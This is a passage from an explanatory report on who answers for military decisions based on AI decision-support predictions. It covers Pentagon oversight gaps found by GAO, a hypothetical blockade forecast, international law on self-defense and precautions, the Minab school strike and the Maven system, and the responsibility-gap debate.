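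The headquarters can also check whether warnings have consequences before anyone reviews them, which none of these measures shows. It can compare the times of each alert and its review with the time of the first action that followed the alert, such as a fuel delivery or a change of flight plan. If action regularly comes before the review, the system is not advisory, however careful the review is.

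CSET recommends similar monitoring on a larger scale. Units would regularly requalify to use a decision-support system, and would share performance figures with outside testers. Each unit would have an officer who records the system's flaws and the users' mistakes, as safety officers record accidents.

### What the Government Accountability Office found

The Pentagon has few people to oversee work of this kind. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the department's "Responsible AI" program in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports 378 AI uses across the department as of February. Officials described the program's central division as responsible for building trust through testing, evaluation and monitoring. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*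 (2026), only three of the division's ten authorized positions were filled in February, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles. Most had taken at least first steps to follow those principles, which the Pentagon set out in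 a memo rather than a binding instruction.

Ten projects cannot represent all 378. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and officials may not know about monitoring plans that their projects have. GAO's published findings do not cover how often users reject wrong outputs. But seeded-error tests and audits of reversals need staff, and a unit that does not monitor its system after deployment will not notice if its users stop catching mistakes. The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and to address the staff shortage, but GAO told NPR that the Pentagon had done neither by October 22.

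## Who answers for a decision based on a prediction

When nobody monitors a system, wrong warnings are more likely to reach a commander who acts on them. Suppose the commander trusts the invented figure of 64.5 percent and sends the fleet. The rival was only planning an exercise, but it mistakes the approaching ships for an attack and opens fire, and 40 sailors die.

People can answer for those deaths in several ways. Legal liability means a court can punish a person or order someone to pay. Command responsibility is a form of criminal liability under which commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. Officers also use the phrase for a commander's general duty to answer for the unit, and they can lose a command on that ground without having broken a law. Political accountability means leaders have to explain themselves to a parliament and to voters,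 who can remove them. Moral blame doesn't require an institution and depends on what people knew, could have found out and could have changed.

A person can be cleared of one kind of responsibility and still face another. After the surprise attack of October 1973, an Israeli commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, called for removing the chief of staff, the head of military intelligence and other officers. It cleared Prime Minister Golda Meir of direct responsibility and left parliament and the voters to judge the political responsibility of ministers. She resigned amid public protests within days of the commission's first report.

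### Six people behind one wrong warning

In the blockade case, at least six people could have stopped the error, which came from counting the same evidence twice.

| Person | Possible failure | Most likely way to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Built a model that treats warships and ferries as independent | Contract penalties |
| Data supplier | Delivered exercise records with the ferries missing | Contract penalties |
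| Tester | Never checked whether the indicators overlap | Discipline |
| Analyst | Passed on the figure without questioning it | Discipline |
| Commander | Sailed without asking what the figure assumed | Loss of command or court-martial |
| Minister | Put the system into service with too few testers | Parliament and voters |

The developer has strong legal protection in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed on the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down sued the government and companies that had worked on the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected the suit because US law bars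 such claims when they arise from combat.

A state can owe compensation for what its armed forces do even if no individual committed a crime. In 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

### Acting before a blockade begins

UN General Assembly Resolution 3314 (1974) lists the blockade of a state's ports or coasts by another state's armed forces as an act of aggression. The resolution leaves aside questions of recognition when it uses the word "state", so a rival that blockaded an island such as Taiwan could not escape the definition just by refusing to recognize the island's government. Lawyers would still dispute whether such a territory is a state. The resolution isn't a treaty, and the Security Council can still decide that a particular act was not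 aggression, for instance because it was too minor.

An act of aggression does not automatically give its victim the right to use force. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs," and the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. There would be a strong case for counting a naval blockade that cut off an island's food and fuel. A coast guard "quarantine" that stopped a few ships for inspection would be harder to classify.

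Using force in response to a predicted blockade raises a further problem because no attack has happened yet. Many states read Article 51 literally and reject any use of force before an attack. Others, including the United States and Britain, accept self-defense against an imminent attack but disagree about what "imminent" means. The traditional test comes from letters that US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote after British forces destroyed the American steamer Caroline in 1837. He wrote that the need for self-defense had to be "instant, overwhelming," and leave no other means and no time to deliberate. A warning that covers the next 30 days can hardly meet that test, since it gives the commander time to deliberate.

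In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a broader test based on how soon an attack would come, how likely it is, whether it fits a pattern of attacks, how much harm it would do and whether there will be another chance to stop it. Bethlehem was writing about armed groups rather than states, but the British government endorsed his factors in 2017. Critics fear that the test lets a government attack based on its own forecasts. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to prevent Iraq from building nuclear weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

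Probability is a factor in Bethlehem's test, but there is no agreed legal threshold. At 17.9 percent, the case for using force would be weak even under his test, because a blockade would follow fewer than one in five such warnings and the commander could still send reconnaissance. At 64.5 percent, officials would have a better argument, but it would depend on an error in the model.

The commander does not need to claim self-defense to send the fleet through international waters. The UN Charter also prohibits threats of force, but moving warships is not in itself a threat. The commander would need to claim self-defense to let the crews fire on the rival's ships based on what the software predicted those ships would do.

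### Precautions and the reasonable commander

Once fighting has begun, the law of war governs each attack, no matter who started the war. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes the rule as binding custom. What is feasible depends on the time, the resources and the situation. If attackers are unsure whether a school is civilian, they must presume that it is.

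The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, quoted in Lawfare, lets commanders treat such a building as a military target only if the available information, "evaluated in good faith," indicates that it is one. Commanders must be diligent in taking precautions, but the manual does not require them to take every possible one.

Courts judge commanders by what they knew or could reasonably have learned at the time. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic had his troops devastate northern Norway because he expected Soviet forces to pursue them. An American tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that the destruction could well look unnecessary in hindsight, but acquitted him on that charge because he had acted within the limits of honest judgment, given the conditions as they appeared to him. It convicted him of other crimes. Later case law has emphasized diligence as well as honesty. In the *Galić* case of 2003,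 the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected if they had made reasonable use of the available information.

A commander can therefore act lawfully on a prediction that turns out to be wrong, but not if the commander ignored readily available evidence. Human Rights Watch adds that a military that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot use lack of time as an excuse. An officer who has only an hour to decide because missiles are approaching is in a different position from one who is rushed because a minister wanted a thousand strikes by morning.

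### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, most of them children. According to press reports, an initial US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible.

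The error concerned an existing building, so attackers could have checked it in a way that is impossible with a forecast. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The most detailed account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times and based largely on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. By 2017 the school had its own walls and entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a soccer pitch. A US analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

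NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old images, which did not show the school. That report is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image.

The military relied heavily on AI throughout the campaign. Senior officials said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month. In the Bloomberg account, the Minab site was in Maven under its outdated label, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. With Maven, staff did in minutes some of the planning that had previously taken hours.

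None of this shows that AI chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes this point and notes that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, says people make the final targeting decisions. It is not publicly known whether a machine-learning model raised the site's priority or Maven only passed on a label that people had failed to correct.

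Early accounts blamed people for the error. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) blamed the people who compiled the target lists and missed the changes in the images. Albergotti thought AI would probably not have made this error, since a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have revealed the school.

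By September, officials involved in the inquiry also cited overreliance on AI. They said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it was unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added features that look for such flaws.

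The March and September accounts could both be true. Analysts could have failed to correct the label, and targeting staff could then have trusted the software to catch the mistake. But most of the sources are anonymous, and some may want to shift blame away from their own organization or toward another.

The officials also pointed to staff cuts and the rush to finalize targets. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the site. These reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the error.

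In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, had not adequately verified it and had acted recklessly. If so, someone had a specific reason to look at the site, which makes the failure to check a recent image harder to excuse.

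The mission's findings are not legally binding. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission also concluded that the school building itself was the intended point of impact. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

Just Security concluded in March, on the facts known then, that a war crimes case under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, was unlikely to succeed because such crimes generally require intent and knowledge. It considered a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law more realistic. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and willfully or negligently failed to perform it. Just Security and the UN mission disagree partly about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime and partly about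 what the people involved knew.

Just Security also doubts that command responsibility would apply, because it found no sign that anyone had warned commanders of the wrong label. It describes the test as knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information. The Rome Statute applies the conscious disregard standard to civilian superiors, while a military commander can be liable for what he "should have known." Under either standard, a subordinate must have committed a crime. The doctrine does not apply if the subordinates only made honest mistakes, even if the commander ran the headquarters badly.

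Boothby (2026) writes in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that Iran appears to have breached the law of war by placing a school so close to a military compound. Even if it did, the attacker must still verify the target.

Political accountability has been slow. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and in July he said he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what happened. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months but officials planned to withhold its report until after the elections. Members of Congress had proposed legislation to force its release. If officials kept to that plan, people voted on November 3 without seeing the report. O'Connor writes that Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their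 party's losses that day.

O'Connor also quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who argues that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Targeting software does not address whether more strikes will win the war, so political leaders have to answer for that judgment.

### What a commander must know about a system

At Minab, the staff's mistaken expectations of Maven may have mattered more than any ignorance of how its models worked. A commander can reasonably rely on a neural network without understanding its mathematics, but needs to know which errors the system is designed to detect and which ones people have to catch.

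Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that the legal duty to verify targets extends to checking the AI system's accuracy and reliability. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* claims that such systems can already flag old data, so failing to configure them properly would itself violate the duty to take precautions. That claim is hard to reconcile with Palantir's position and with the report that it added such checks only after the strike. If Maven had no such function, the fault would lie in assuming that it did rather than in failing to turn it on.

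*The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* argues that a reasonable decision depends on a fair evaluation of the supporting evidence, including its sources, data and methods. For a blockade warning, the commander should know how old the images are, how the system performed in tests on similar forecasts and whether the developer has changed the model since those tests.

A reasonable commander would ask the staff whether anyone had checked the indicators for overlap, though nobody would expect the commander to find the double counting personally. If the staff didn't know whether anyone had checked, the commander would have good reason not to send the fleet based on that figure.

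### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, because its behavior was outside anyone's knowledge or control. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), arguing that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning after it is built may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee.

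Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon doing something that would be a war crime if a person did it. It seems unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the weapon might choose its own targets, or the commander if orders did not determine what it attacked. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, since a just war requires that someone answer for each death.

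With decision-support software, a person still makes the decision, so there seems to be no responsibility gap. There could be one if the commander had no way of noticing an error and the developer had no way of foreseeing it. Neither case discussed here fits that description, because people could have prevented both errors using knowledge they already had. Navies are known to borrow ferries for exercises, so a competent tester could have found the double counting. At Minab, an analyst had recorded changes to the site seven years earlier.

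Critics of Sparrow reply that responsibility lies with the people who decide to deploy a system and rely on it. Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that responsibility should be shared among the people who set the conditions under which a machine acts, including senior commanders and civilian leaders. On this view, officials who field a system they know is unpredictable are responsible for taking that risk, much as a person who lets a dangerous dog loose is responsible if it bites someone.

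This reply works well when officials were reckless. It is less satisfying when they tested the system carefully, took a reasonable risk and people died anyway. The officials are responsible for the risk, but it may be wrong to blame them for the deaths, just as a careful surgeon may lose a patient without being at fault. Sharing responsibility also has a practical danger, because when dozens of people each contribute a little to an error, an inquiry may find that nobody did enough to deserve punishment.

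The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite outcome, in which one person takes too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares some human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both stressed operator error, although the operators had been working with confusing automation.

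A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But federal investigators also faulted Uber for inadequate oversight of its drivers and a poor safety culture.

People in the middle of an organization can be blamed even when no AI is involved. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, believing it to be a Yugoslav military supply office. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

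In the blockade case, the analyst is the most likely crumple zone. If alerts arrive faster than anyone can check them, the analyst's name will still be on the approval, even though the people who set the alert threshold and the staffing level made a proper check impossible. An inquiry will identify only the analyst unless it asks who could have changed the workload as well as who approved the warning.

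### Whether an explanation equips or excuses

After a decision fails, the system's explanation of its prediction becomes evidence. If the explanation for a predicted blockade was that warships were leaving port, and the commander relied on it, a defense lawyer could cite it to show that the decision had a reason. That defense would be weak if the commander had never asked how often warships leave port without a blockade following. An explanation helps a commander answer for a decision when the staff can check something in it and do so. An unchecked explanation gives the commander a reason to cite but doesn't make the decision better justified.

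A more detailed explanation also makes it harder for a commander to plead ignorance. If the screen had stated that the model treats warships and ferries as independent, the commander could not say that nobody had disclosed the assumption. Holding the commander responsible for knowing it is fair if the statement was clear and there was time to act on it. But a developer could fill the screen with cautions that nobody can read in the time available, then point to them after an accident. The cautions would then protect the developer and leave the users to take the blame, as Elish fears.

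A model's written rationale can mislead an inquiry as well as a commander. If the model based its prediction mainly on radio traffic but its rationale cited ship reports, investigators who trust the rationale may spend months examining those reports. A commander who relied on the rationale in good faith deserves less blame than an official who supplied it knowing that nobody had tested whether it reflected the actual basis for the prediction.

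Just Security raises a related concern about Minab. If Maven took in the old label without verifying it, the software may have made an existing error look analytically sound. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) likewise treats the strike as an example of what can happen when old intelligence enters systems built to turn it into decisions quickly.

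### What a usable record contains

Investigators can judge a decision fairly only if they can reconstruct what the commander saw. The table shows a hypothetical record for the blockade warning.

| What to keep | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Data | Port images from May 3 and 6; ferry notice from May 5 |
| Model version and settings | Version 4.2, installed May 1; treats indicators as independent |
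| Output and explanation as shown | "64.5 percent. Warships have left port as before past crises." |
| Alternatives | Sail or wait; screen did not offer more reconnaissance or mention an exercise |
| Human reasons | "The ferries convinced me. I did not ask about exercises." |
| Time | Alert at 06:10, opened at 06:42, order to sail at 07:05 |

This record would divide the blame more accurately than an approval log. The commander spent 23 minutes on the warning, which was enough time to ask about exercises. But the designers had left out the most likely alternative explanation. Version 4.2 of the model had also been in use for only a few days, so investigators would want to know who had tested it.

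The headquarters has to save the data and the output at the time of the decision, because newer images may replace the old ones and a language model can give a different answer and different reasons when rerun. Testers can run removal tests afterward only if someone has kept the exact version of the model.

The commander's reasons also have to be on file before anyone knows how the decision turned out. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew the outcome of an event judged that outcome to have been more likely than people who did not know it did, and were mostly unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Investigators who know that 40 people died will see the warning as obviously weak, though they would have seen the same warning as obviously strong if a blockade had followed.

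Detailed records take time to write in a crisis, and officers who expect a trial may write them to help their legal defense. Some headquarters may also treat a complete file as proof of a careful decision. At Minab, the analyst's remarks from 2019 later helped investigators understand the error, but they did not protect the school because they were in the wrong system. A record also does little for political accountability if nobody outside the military can see it. Governments have good reasons to hide intelligence sources, but they could still give the full file to an independent inspector or a parliamentary committee.

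### Rules that reach decision support

Few rules deal directly with software that only advises. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomy, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." But it applies only to weapon systems, so, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, it does not cover a blockade warning.

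The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Its definition of these weapons includes ones that use autonomy to point out or rank potential targets. A targeting program connected directly to artillery might therefore fall partly within the directive's scope, but the same program would not if it were used only for planning.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, is broader. It expressly includes decision-support systems and calls for oversight by senior officials, testing, defined uses and training that covers automation bias. But it is not legally binding, so no court can hold a government liable for ignoring it.

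The ICRC holds that the law of war places obligations on people, who cannot transfer them to a machine. Its recommendations on decision support are nonbinding. The European Union's AI Act is binding but excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare, but lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software counts as one.

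Support from the major powers has weakened at the REAIM summits, international conferences on responsible military AI. The United States and China both backed a general call to action at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The declaration affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command.

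The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024. It affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of such systems and asked governments for their views. A second resolution, a year later, arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons had a mandate until a review conference in November 2026. Those talks concern weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, so even if they produced a treaty, national law and the armed forces' own procedures would probably still govern the use of blockade warnings.
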